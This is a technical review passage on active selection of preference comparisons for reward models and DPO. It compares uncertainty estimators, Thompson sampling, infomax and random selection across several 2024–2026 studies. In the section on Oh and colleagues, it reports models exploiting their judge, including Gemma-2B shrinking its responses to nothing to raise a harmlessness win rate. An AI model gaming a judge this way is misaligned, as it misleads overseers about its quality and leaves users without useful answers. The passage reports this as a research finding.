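Predicted probabilities are usually checked for calibration, which means that among pairs where the model gives the first response a 70% chance, that response should win about 70% of the time. But a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the responses appear in random order, and it is useless for choosing comparisons. Checking whether upper and lower bounds hold has the same weakness, since bounds of 0% and 100% are never wrong. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts the pairs whose score intervals don't overlap and measures how often the model predicts the winner correctly among them.

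Gleave and Irving tested epistemic uncertainty more directly. They trained a reward model on a full dataset of human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew simulated labels from it to train an ensemble. They then compared the ensemble's variance on each pair with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error. With human labels, the same kind of model had well-calibrated probabilities, so the usual calibration check would not have revealed the problem.

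Joint predictions offer another test, which doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. A joint prediction gives the probability of a whole combination of labels. Osband and colleagues use the example of a drawing that people might call a rabbit or a duck. A network may give each answer 50% because the drawing is ambiguous or because the network needs more training. Its joint prediction for two people's answers shows which. If the drawing is ambiguous, the first answer doesn't change the prediction for the second, but if the network lacks data, the first answer may be enough to predict the second.

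The same calculation works for the two pairs in the table. Under model 1, the chance that two raters both prefer A in pair 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Under models 2 and 3 it is 0.25 and 0.04, so the average is 0.31. For pair 2 the average is 0.25. Once the first rater has chosen A, the predicted chance that the second will agree is 0.31/0.50, or 62%, for pair 1 but still 50% for pair 2. The difference between the two averages, 0.06, is the variance for pair 1 in the table.

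A fuller test scores a model by the logarithm of the joint probability it gives to the labels people chose for several different inputs. To score well, the model must represent how learning the label for one input should change its predictions for the others. Osband and colleagues proved that good joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions, while a model that predicts single labels well can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

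*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses a bandit to illustrate the problem. All the arms but one pay out half the time at random. The last arm either always pays or never does, with equal probability. The chance of a payout on the next trial is 50% for every arm, so predictions about single trials can't identify the arm worth testing. Predictions about two trials together can, because the chance of two payouts in a row is 50% for the last arm and 25% for the others. The last arm is worth testing because one trial reveals whether it always pays or never does.

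The same paper found that most uncertainty methods performed about the same on single predictions in a benchmark of artificial classification problems, but differed clearly on joint ones. The epinet matched large ensembles with far less computation. Osband and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, it gave better joint predictions than 100 separately trained networks while using fewer parameters than two of them. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found a similar advantage on images unlike those in the training data. But people nearly always give the same image the same label, so image labels are much less noisy than human preferences.

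### Active against random selection, estimator by estimator

Zhou and Biyik compared five estimators on 12 simulated control tasks from the D4RL benchmark, including running robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each reward model started with eight labelled pairs. A selection rule then picked 60 more from a pool of 150,000 by estimating how much information each answer would give about the model's weights. A simulated rater labelled the pairs and chose the worse behaviour in roughly 5–15% of cases.

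Each estimator also had a version that requested random pairs. The table shows how much the selection rule improved over random selection on an overall measure of how well and how quickly the reward model learned to predict held-out labels. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least that large if selection made no difference.

| Estimator | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
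| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of last-layer weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection helped the ensemble most and failed with dropout. PreferenceEKF had the highest average score of the five, but it scored about the same with active selection as with random questions. It led the active ensemble by 0.05 and would still have led by about 0.04 with random questions, so most of its advantage came from how it learned from labels rather than which labels it requested. Zhou and Biyik suggest that it overfits the first eight labels less than the other methods do.

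When Zhou and Biyik switched to selecting pairs by disagreement, as Christiano and colleagues had done, active PreferenceEKF no longer beat the version that chose pairs at random, even on average. In a further test with crowd workers' labels, active selection did not beat random selection for any of the five estimators. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which their method does not model. They also trained control programs with the reward models from the simulated labels, and the programs performed similarly whichever estimator had produced the reward model.

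The active version of PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes to train, compared with about 6 hours for the Laplace approximation and 13 hours for random sampling of last-layer weights. The ensemble took about five times as long as PreferenceEKF. Much of the difference arose because the other methods retrained on all earlier labels at every step. When Zhou and Biyik limited them to about as much computation as PreferenceEKF used, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn the preferences.

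### What a shared language model leaves out

The robotics networks learned from scratch, while reward models for text nearly always start from a pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving argue that this makes ensembles less useful. They fine-tuned every member from the same 417-million-parameter model and used the ensemble to choose 4,096 labels from about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. Selecting pairs by disagreement between members, by Thompson sampling or by how close the predicted preference was to 50% did no better than random selection. They suspect that the members stayed too similar to one another, and that the noise in raters' answers varied so much between pairs that it hid the differences in epistemic uncertainty. They studied only one task, in which random selection may have been hard to beat.

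Freezing the language model restricts the ensemble members further. As with the linear designs, the calculated uncertainty misses any difference that the features don't capture, and adding heads doesn't help. An epinet's fixed random part can avoid this if it receives the original input, as it did in Osband and colleagues' work on images. The scores would then vary with z, but the trainable part would still receive only the features, so it could not learn from a label how the difference should affect the score.

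Ensembles of adapters are a compromise. Each member slightly changes the language model's internal features, so members can disagree about what the text contains as well as how to score it, but the language model has to run once per member for every response. A developer might do better to try changing the starting model first. In *RewardUQ*'s comparison, the language model's size and initial training made the most difference. *RewardUQ* argues that most earlier projects would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling.

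Whether extra computation is worthwhile depends on the price of labels. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. A method that doubled the computing bill would have had to save more than two thirds of the labels to break even. The lawyers' judgements in *JudgmentBench* cost an average of $16 each. At that price, 5,000 labels would cost $80,000, and saving two of them would cover the extra $25.

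## How many labels did Google DeepMind's experiments save?

Google DeepMind has claimed the largest savings from choosing comparisons by uncertainty. In 2024, its researchers reported that choosing which responses to compare cut the number of labels about tenfold. In March 2026, they reported another tenfold saving in an experiment that also trained the language model, and predicted a thousandfold saving for a project with a million labels. Simulated raters supplied the labels in both experiments.

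### Choosing two responses out of 100

Dwaracherla and colleagues ran the 2024 experiment in batches of 32 prompts, drawn at random from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each prompt, Google's small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses. An exploration rule selected two of them, and the simulated rater picked the one it preferred. The researchers updated the reward model after each batch and used it to choose the next pairs.

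To test a reward model, the researchers had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and used the reward model to choose the best. They did not train the language model. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer the chosen response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

The simulated rater was another reward model, built from the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. It matched the human label in 75.5% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. For each new pair, it scored both responses and picked the winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability. Two draws for the same pair matched 62% of the time on average, as they would if a typical pair split raters about 75 to 25. Anthropic's researchers reported 63% agreement on their own data, so the simulated labels were about as noisy as human ones.

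The experiment compared four rules:

- Passive exploration compares two responses sampled at random from the language model. This is the usual practice in RLHF.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and picks each response with a probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. If one response scores 0.8 higher than another, it is about twice as likely to be picked at a temperature of 1 and about 3,000 times as likely at 0.1. Low temperatures worked best, so in practice the rule compared the responses with the highest predicted scores.
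- Infomax uses an ensemble of ten heads and picks the pair for which their predicted preferences vary most. Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of rule for video clips.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes its favourite response, then does the same again for the opponent. If both draws give the same response, it redraws the opponent up to 30 times before settling for a random one.

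This version of double Thompson sampling is simpler than Wu and Liu's. It has no confidence bounds, and it never compares a response with itself.

Infomax and double Thompson sampling can choose very different pairs from the same ensemble. Suppose three heads give four responses these scores.

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
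| C | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −1.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The three heads' predictions differ most for C against D. They give C an 82%, 18% and 50% chance of winning, a variance of 0.067, compared with 0.008 for A against B. Infomax therefore selects C and D for comparison, although all three heads score both far below A and B. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B because every head gives one of those two its highest score.

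### Why infomax led early and fell behind

Infomax performed very well in the early batches but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling, which reached the highest win rate of the four. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept selecting comparisons for their information, whether or not that information helped to find good responses. This probably does little harm at the start, when the heads have had almost no training and a comparison between any two very different responses can help them separate good answers from bad ones. Once they can do that, their remaining disagreement may be about responses like C and D, which the reward model would never choose in the test.

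Boltzmann exploration also concentrates on promising responses. It did best among the rules that used a single reward model, but still much worse than double Thompson sampling. Unlike double Thompson sampling, it has no measure of how uncertain the model's scores are. To show how this matters, the researchers traced a single prompt, which they picked because the two methods had settled on different responses. The simulated rater preferred one response to the other 57.5% of the time. The reward model trained with double Thompson sampling sometimes predicted less than 50%, but the upper end of its uncertainty interval stayed above 50%, and after 40,000 labels it predicted the right winner. The model trained with Boltzmann exploration ended up scoring the wrong response higher.

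### The tenfold saving

Double Thompson sampling needed roughly 3,000 labels (94 batches) to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000 (938 batches). The results are averages over five runs.

The ratio depends on where one measures it, because all the win-rate curves appeared to level off. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in labels. For example, if passive exploration gained only one percentage point between 15,000 and 30,000 labels, a method that was one point better at 15,000 labels would appear to save half the labels. The researchers saw signs that the percentage saved grew with the amount of data, but described their plots as inconclusive.

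The researchers attribute the levelling off to the reward model's limited capacity. In a separate test, widening the single model's heads from 128 units to as many as 2,048 brought no substantial improvement, so the frozen features from Gemini Nano may have been the real limit.

The way the researchers stored labels may have favoured the faster method. Each reward model trained on a buffer holding only the most recent 3,200 labels. All 3,000 labels from double Thompson sampling would fit, but the buffer had dropped about nine tenths of the 30,000 labels from passive exploration. The model's weights would still reflect some of the dropped labels, and every method used the same buffer, but a project that paid for 30,000 labels would normally train on all of them.

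Saving labels this way also requires more computation. Choosing from 100 candidates for each of 3,000 labels means generating 300,000 responses, while passive exploration needs 60,000 for its 30,000 labels. The extra computation is worthwhile when a label costs a dollar, because Gemini Nano is a small model and its responses cost little to generate.

### Training the language model at the same time

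The 2026 experiment removed the largest simplification by training the language model as well as the reward model. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the researchers started from a fine-tuned Gemma model with nine billion parameters and used about 200,000 training prompts. The simulated rater was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data. The win rate was the trained model's chance of beating the starting model, as judged by the same simulator.

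The researchers compared four ways of running RLHF.

| Variant | Model that writes the responses | When training happens | Pair sent to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels | Two sampled responses |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | After every 400 batches | Two sampled responses |
| Online | Current model | After every batch | Two random responses out of 16 |
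| Information-directed | Current model | After every batch | The most uncertain pair out of 16 |

In offline training, all the labels are for responses from the starting model, so as the language model improves, the reward model must score responses unlike any in its training data. Periodic training reduces this problem by retraining both models from their starting points on all the labels so far, then generating the next responses with the new language model. Retraining more often helps, but each retraining takes more compute than the last.

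The online variant avoids retraining from scratch by making a small update to both models after each batch of 64 labels. It also makes more use of the reward model. For each labelled prompt, the language model trains on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest predicted scores among the 16 responses. The researchers then draw 64 more prompts, which no rater sees, and take two pairs from each in the same way. So for each pair the simulated rater labels, the language model generates 32 responses and trains on three additional pairs that only the reward model has judged.

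The researchers also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was much worse than the online variant.

### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided it, but both led to a lower win rate. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal.

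Leaving out the penalty for drift, the rule changes the probability of response A in proportion to

P(A beats B) − ½ + ε.

Training uses each pair in both orders. Suppose the reward model gives A an 80% chance of beating B. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25. The model still learns to prefer A, but the positive signal is now stronger than the negative one. If the reward model rates the responses equally, both signals are +0.05 instead of zero.

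In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, this constant would make no difference on average. If a model samples responses in proportion to their probabilities and training pushes them all up equally, the pushes cancel because the probabilities must add up to 1. But most of the training pairs here are the best and worst of 16 responses, which are not a representative sample, so the pushes need not cancel. Weakening the downward pushes probably helps because lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of the model's other possible responses, including nonsense.

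*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes a similar idea in AsymRE, a 2025 method for stabilizing training on responses that the current model did not write. AsymRE lowers the baseline that the training rule subtracts from each reward, so that good responses count for more. Lowering the baseline has the same effect as adding a constant.

The nudge matters for label efficiency because a method that collapses after a few hundred batches can't use further labels, however well it chooses them. The nudge plays no part in choosing which comparisons the rater sees.

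### A hundred opinions on 120 pairs

The information-directed variant adds an ensemble of 100 randomized prior networks to the reward model. They all share the main network's features, so they add well under 5% to its nine billion parameters. The ensemble only chooses questions, while a separate head trained on the same labels provides the scores for training the language model.

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, the method computes the variance of the predicted preference across the 100 members, then sends the pair with the highest variance to the simulated rater. One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label on it could only have taught the model about phrasing.

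This is the infomax rule that fell behind in 2024. The researchers used it because a high variance indicates an informative answer, but that doesn't explain the earlier result. One possible explanation for its success is that the responses now came from a language model that improved during training. In 2024, Gemini Nano kept producing the same mixture of good and bad responses, so infomax could keep selecting the bad ones. A model that has learned to avoid bad responses produces fewer of them to select. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of 100 also gives infomax fewer chances to select strange pairs. A direct comparison with double Thompson sampling in the new setting would test this explanation.

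### What came from updating and what from selection

The information-directed variant needed about 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 to reach. This tenfold saving was measured, but it combines the effects of updating the models continuously and choosing which pairs to label.

Periodic and online training, which don't choose pairs by uncertainty, both had higher win rates than offline training, but The Weekly Salt notes that neither matched the information-directed method. Online updating therefore accounts for part of the saving, and choosing pairs by uncertainty accounts for less than a factor of ten. The two savings multiply, so if the online variant had needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, for example, online updating would have saved a factor of 4 and the information-directed method a further factor of 2.5.

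Even that remaining factor would not measure the effect of selection alone, because the researchers also changed the head that scores responses. They replaced a single linear layer with a network that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. This could have improved the reward model and raised the win rate even with random pairs. Isolating the effect of selection would require a fifth variant with the new head and random pairs. The 2024 experiment isolates it better, because infomax and double Thompson sampling used the same ensemble and differed in how they chose pairs.

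Offline training is also a weak baseline. A developer who receives labels in weekly batches can refit the models several times, which is closer to the periodic variant, and should therefore expect a less than tenfold saving in labels from switching to the information-directed method. At 20,000 labels, offline and periodic training may show no difference, because the periodic variant first retrains after 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels.

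### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The thousandfold figure is a projection. The researchers fitted a curve to the win rates of the offline and information-directed variants and extended both curves far beyond the data. The formula for the win rate after n labels is

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The share of comparisons that the trained model loses is 1 − w, and it shrinks as a power of the number of labels. The exponent b determines how fast.

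Two points on the projection are enough to compare the exponents. The new method matches 200,000 offline labels with 20,000, and the researchers predict that it would match a billion with a million. Two methods have the same win rate when (n/a)^b is the same for both. Between the two points, the new method's labels increase 50-fold and the offline labels 5,000-fold, so

50^(b of the new method) = 5,000^(b of offline).

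The ratio of the exponents is ln 5,000 / ln 50 = 8.52/3.91, or about 2.2. If offline RLHF needed 100 times as many labels to halve its share of losses, the new method would need about 8 times as many. The projected saving therefore grows with the number of labels, from tenfold at 20,000 to about 150-fold at 200,000 and 1,000-fold at a million.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the saving when extrapolating this far. If the ratio of the exponents were 1.8 instead of 2.2, and 20,000 labels on one curve still matched 200,000 on the other, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. With a ratio of 2.5, it would be about 3,500-fold.

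The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving until they win every comparison, but the curves in the 2024 experiment appeared to level off. Training the whole language model may raise this limit but might not remove it. If the new method levelled off first, its advantage would stop growing and then shrink. If offline RLHF levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the saving would have no finite value. The second outcome is quite plausible, because a billion comparisons of the starting model's responses may reveal little about the much better responses that a trained model writes.

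The projection also requires either that repeated questions about the same prompts remain as useful as new ones, or that the developer find many more prompts of the same kind. With 200,000 prompts, a million labels would use each prompt five times, and a billion would use each one 5,000 times.

A developer could test part of this projection by collecting a million labels with the new method and checking whether the win rate follows the fitted curve. Nobody is likely to test the offline part, because it would take a billion labels, which would cost $100 million even at ten cents each.

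### One simulator for training and testing

In each experiment, the same simulator labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses. The win rate therefore measures how well a method learned the simulator's preferences. If the simulator rates long or confidently worded answers higher than people would, a language model can raise its win rate by learning to write them. A method that learns faster may also pick up such errors faster. The methods can still be compared, because all of them learned from the same simulator, but the tenfold saving might not be as large when learning what people want.

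Win rates can diverge sharply from benchmark accuracy. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on labels from a weak reward model and used that reward model to judge them. Win rates often exceeded 90%, while accuracy on standard benchmarks sometimes fell by more than ten percentage points. Google DeepMind's simulators were much stronger, which makes such an extreme failure less likely. Google DeepMind's researchers give the example of a problem about walking speeds, which the information-directed model solved and the offline model got wrong. This is a gain on one question, and showing how common such gains are would require a benchmark or an independent judge.

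Google DeepMind also withheld details needed to reproduce the 2026 results. Another team could build an ensemble of the same size and select pairs in the same way, but if this reduced the number of labels needed by only a factor of three, the team could not tell whether the original claim was too high or its own settings were wrong. The settings could matter a great deal because the method collapses without the right adjustment. The offline variant's settings matter too, because a poorly tuned baseline makes any alternative look more efficient.

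The Weekly Salt similarly considers the saving within the simulator the most solid result, and is less confident that the projected growth would hold with "real annotators, different prompt mixes, or stronger base models".

### Evidence from another laboratory

No independent team appears to have replicated either experiment, but Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, tested a related method with openly available models. They trained language models with online DPO and had an ensemble vote for the best of 20 responses to each prompt. The ensemble supplied the label itself when it largely agreed, and a simulated rater labelled a pair on which it disagreed when the votes were split. The comparison method, ordinary online DPO, used the simulated rater to label a pair for every prompt.

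AlpacaEval 2 is an important addition because its judge played no part in the training. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO scored 40.6% after 6,600 labels, while online DPO scored 40.5% after 38,400. On a smaller Qwen model, AERO scored 13.6% after 6,800 labels, compared with 12.9% for online DPO after 64,000. The savings were roughly sixfold and ninefold. However, these results come from single runs, and on a small Llama model AERO's early score of 10.0% was slightly below the 10.2% that online DPO reached after 38,400 labels, before it dropped to 8.8%.

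Part of AERO's saving comes from training on the ensemble's own labels, which don't require the rater. To check whether the choice of prompts also mattered, Singhal and colleagues picked the same proportion of prompts at random to send to the simulated rater. The win rate, averaged over three runs, was lower than AERO's at every label budget they compared, and the area under the win-rate curve was smaller in each run. They made this comparison with the reward model that had supplied the training labels, so the independent judge's results confirm the overall saving but not the part that came from choosing the prompts.

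## Does active selection beat random selection in direct preference optimization?

Most of the rules in the last two sections need an ensemble to estimate uncertainty. DPO provides a signal that takes less compute, because the language model's log-ratios, multiplied by β, already serve as scores, called implicit rewards. The margin is the gap between two responses' implicit rewards. A margin of 0 means a rater is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either response, and a margin of 2 means a predicted 88% chance that the rater will prefer the higher-scoring one.

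Margins take little computation once the responses exist, but researchers disagree about whether to ask raters about the pairs with the largest margins or the smallest.

### Asking where the model is most confident

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, chose large margins. On a summarization task, their full rule worked as follows:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and estimate the entropy of the model's responses to each. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many different responses.
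2. Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy and generate two responses to each.
3. Send the 128 pairs with the largest margins to the rater.
4. Retrain from the starting model on all the labels so far, and repeat.

Selecting pairs with large margins is meant to find confident mistakes, because DPO, like reward-model training, gives more weight to surprising labels. At a margin of 2, a label has a weight of 0.88 if it contradicts the model and 0.12 if it confirms it. At a margin of 0, the weight is 0.5 either way. A large margin therefore gives a higher average weight only if the model is wrong more than half the time. The size of the update also depends on how much the two responses differ, which could favour large margins even when the model is usually right.

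The rule can't help choose the first batch. Before training, the model is identical to its starting point, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero.

Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks. They used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters for film reviews and a Pythia model with 805 million for TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for TL;DR.

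| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

On reviews, the combined rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768, a saving of about a third. Muldrew and colleagues still recommend using the margin alone, because estimating entropy takes extra computation and didn't help consistently. Their entropy estimate also favours prompts that call for long answers, because it adds up the uncertainty of every word.

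### Asking where the model is least confident

Ji and colleagues took the opposite approach in active direct preference optimization (ADPO), which adapts their APPO algorithm to DPO. ADPO requests a label only if a pair's margin is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. Unlike APPO, ADPO will keep requesting labels for pairs that split raters evenly, because their margins should stay near zero however many labels it collects.

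The published experiments started from two Zephyr models with about seven billion parameters and drew labels from existing preference datasets. ADPO used 16,000 of 62,000 labels on the first model and 3,652 of 6,751 on the second. Its average scores on three benchmarks of commonsense reasoning and truthfulness were 65.9 and 67.2, compared with 62.8 and 64.7 for ordinary DPO with all the labels. Most of the first model's gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to general instructions, ADPO's length-adjusted win rate was 12.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO's 13.6%.

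These results are impressive for so few labels, but little of the gain seems to come from choosing which pairs to label. Without pseudo-labels, the first model scored 62.9 with 34,000 labels. This saved almost half the labels, but ordinary DPO may also do as well with fewer. In the 2024 version of the paper by Ji and colleagues, which used a slightly different setup with six benchmarks, ordinary DPO scored 58.60 after 35,700 labels and 58.66 after 62,000. Stopping early would therefore have saved 42% of the labels and lowered the score by only 0.06. ADPO without pseudo-labels scored between 58.44 and 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, no better than ordinary DPO with fewer.

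The pseudo-labels raised ADPO's score to 59.01 with 32,000 labels. In the published experiments, about three quarters of the pseudo-labels matched the dataset's own labels. Ji and colleagues didn't try labelling random pairs and using pseudo-labels for the rest, which would show whether the choice of pairs mattered. Heavy use of pseudo-labels may also make the model worse at some tasks. In the 2024 version, a lower threshold cut the number of labels to 16,000, but the model's score on grade-school mathematics fell to 20.4, from 27.9 before training.

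### Returning to ensembles, and using gradients

A margin comes from a single model, so it can't separate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among raters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, therefore train a small reward model with 20 heads alongside the language model. Their agent, SEA, uses a form of Thompson sampling:

1. Generate 20 responses to a prompt with the current language model.
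2. Draw one head at random and take its favourite response.
3. If the rater is paid, choose as opponent the response whose chance of beating the favourite varies most across the heads. If the rater is a live user, draw a second head and take its favourite instead, so that both responses are likely to be good.
4. Update the heads and the language model with the rater's answer.

After the first 1,000 labels, about 30% of the language model's training pairs get their labels from a randomly drawn head instead of the rater.

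Liu and colleagues tested SEA on TL;DR with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and up to 50,000 labels. A Skywork reward model was both the rater and the judge. As the rater, it always picked the response with the higher score, so its labels contained no noise. SEA was two to five times as label-efficient as the main baseline, online DPO, which trains on random pairs of responses from the current model. SEA also learned fastest in a noisier test with GPT-4o mini as the rater, run on the smallest model.

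A separate test on the smallest model provides direct evidence that selection helped. SEA beat online DPO even without the labels from its own heads, and adding those labels improved it further.

On the same small model, infomax gave a better final result than drawing both responses by Thompson sampling. Google DeepMind found the reverse in 2024 with a fixed language model. The difference supports the idea that infomax works better when the language model improves during training. SEA's mixed rule for paid raters did best. Liu and colleagues suggest that two Thompson draws tend to pick similarly good responses, which produce only a weak DPO update.

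*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty in the language model itself. For each pair, it computes the gradient of the margin, which is how much the margin would change with a slight change in each of the model's weights. It then applies the formula from linear designs, √(zᵀM⁻¹z), with gradients in place of feature differences, and updates M after every pick to discourage near-duplicates within a batch.

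A full gradient has one number for every weight, which means billions of numbers. ActiveDPO computes gradients only for small adapters, compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, and scales them to the same magnitude so that response length doesn't bias the selection.

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on TL;DR and on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. In each round, the method chose 50 of 3,000 pairs. Reward models trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the final responses. ActiveDPO generally scored higher than random selection, APO and Muldrew and colleagues' rule, but all the methods scored about the same on TL;DR with Llama-2. The paper compares scores at equal numbers of labels and doesn't report how many labels ActiveDPO saves.

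### A larger test of the large-margin rule

Muldrew and colleagues' rule did less well when other teams tested it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it saved many labels with the smallest Pythia model but did no better than random selection with the largest. When GPT-4o mini supplied the labels, the rule beat random selection at first and then fell behind. Lin and colleagues found that it worked well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama-2. They suggest that pairs with large margins expose mistakes only while the model is still inaccurate, and that labelling them later improves it little because it is usually right about them.

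Oh and colleagues then compared a version of this rule with random selection much more widely. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with online DPO. The tasks were harmlessness and helpfulness, using Anthropic's data, and general instructions, using the UltraFeedback dataset. The judges, which also supplied the training labels, included DeBERTa (a weak reward model), Beaver (a safety model), a strong Skywork model and three sizes of GPT-5. Both selection methods had the same labelling budget, and each result is an average of three runs.

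Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but random selection won all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges. The win rates below are against the model before DPO.

| Task | Model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5 mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
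| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5 mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Two of the actively trained Qwen2.5 models fell just short of 50%, so by this measure the labels had bought no improvement.

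Active selection did have one clear benefit: it kept some models from collapsing. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness with random pairs, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. The runs varied enormously. The Beaver figures for random pairs are roughly what one would see if one run in three lost almost 30 points and the others barely changed. Oh and colleagues describe a collapse in which Gemma-2B's responses under Beaver shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70% because empty responses are harmless.

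Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern on the harmlessness task under DeBERTa, losing 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with active selection. But active selection didn't prevent such losses on general instructions. Under DeBERTa, the same Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs. Under Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average with either method.

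Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule, no model larger than seven billion parameters, and no tasks such as programming or long reasoning. As in the other experiments in this section, no person labelled pairs during training.

### Why random selection did so well

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern pretrained models need only slight adjustment, which leaves little for active selection to improve. Muldrew and colleagues' rule gave weaker results on larger models, which offers some support for this, and Lin and colleagues also expect selection methods to perform more alike as models grow. But random selection took Qwen3-1.7B to an 85% win rate as judged by GPT-5 mini, while active selection reached only 66%, so the model still had a lot to learn from preference data. SEA also kept its advantage over random pairs at 6.9 billion parameters, close to the largest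 size that Oh and colleagues tested.

They also argue that the candidate responses in online DPO are already informative enough because they come from the current model, so even a random pair can expose one of its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that online DPO with random pairs consistently beat DPO on a fixed dataset, which fits this argument. Random selection is therefore a strong baseline, but SEA also draws its candidates from the current model and still found more useful pairs than random selection did.

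Some of the strangest results, such as a rising win rate for empty responses, occurred because the model could exploit the judge. Exploitable judges also make some comparisons uninformative. With Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, both methods won about 97% of the time under DeBERTa, which left little room for a difference between them. But exploitation is a poor explanation for random selection's lead under the GPT-5 judges, where benchmark accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

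The same problem could affect the favourable results. For WebGPT, Lin and colleagues labelled pairs and scored the final model with the same version of DeBERTa that Oh and colleagues chose as their weak judge. They report rewards and win rates but no benchmark accuracy, so some of ActiveDPO's advantage could come from learning the judge's errors faster.

The most likely explanation is that the large-margin rule is poor. It selects confident predictions, which become less useful to check as the model improves, and it does not measure what the model has yet to learn. Rules based on ensembles or gradients did better in the two studies that compared them directly. However, the teams that ran those comparisons designed the winning methods, and Gleave and Irving's ensembles failed to beat random selection on summaries. Running SEA and ActiveDPO on Oh and colleagues' tasks, with the same judges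 and benchmarks, would be a much better test.

Even an accurate measure of uncertainty may not be enough to choose useful questions. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that choosing questions to improve a reward model overall does not necessarily improve the behaviour of the program trained with it. This may be why SEA's mixed rule, which requires one of the two responses to be promising, did better than choosing by uncertainty alone.

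### When the savings cover the overhead

Active selection is worth paying for only if

labels saved × price per label > added computing cost + cost of delay.

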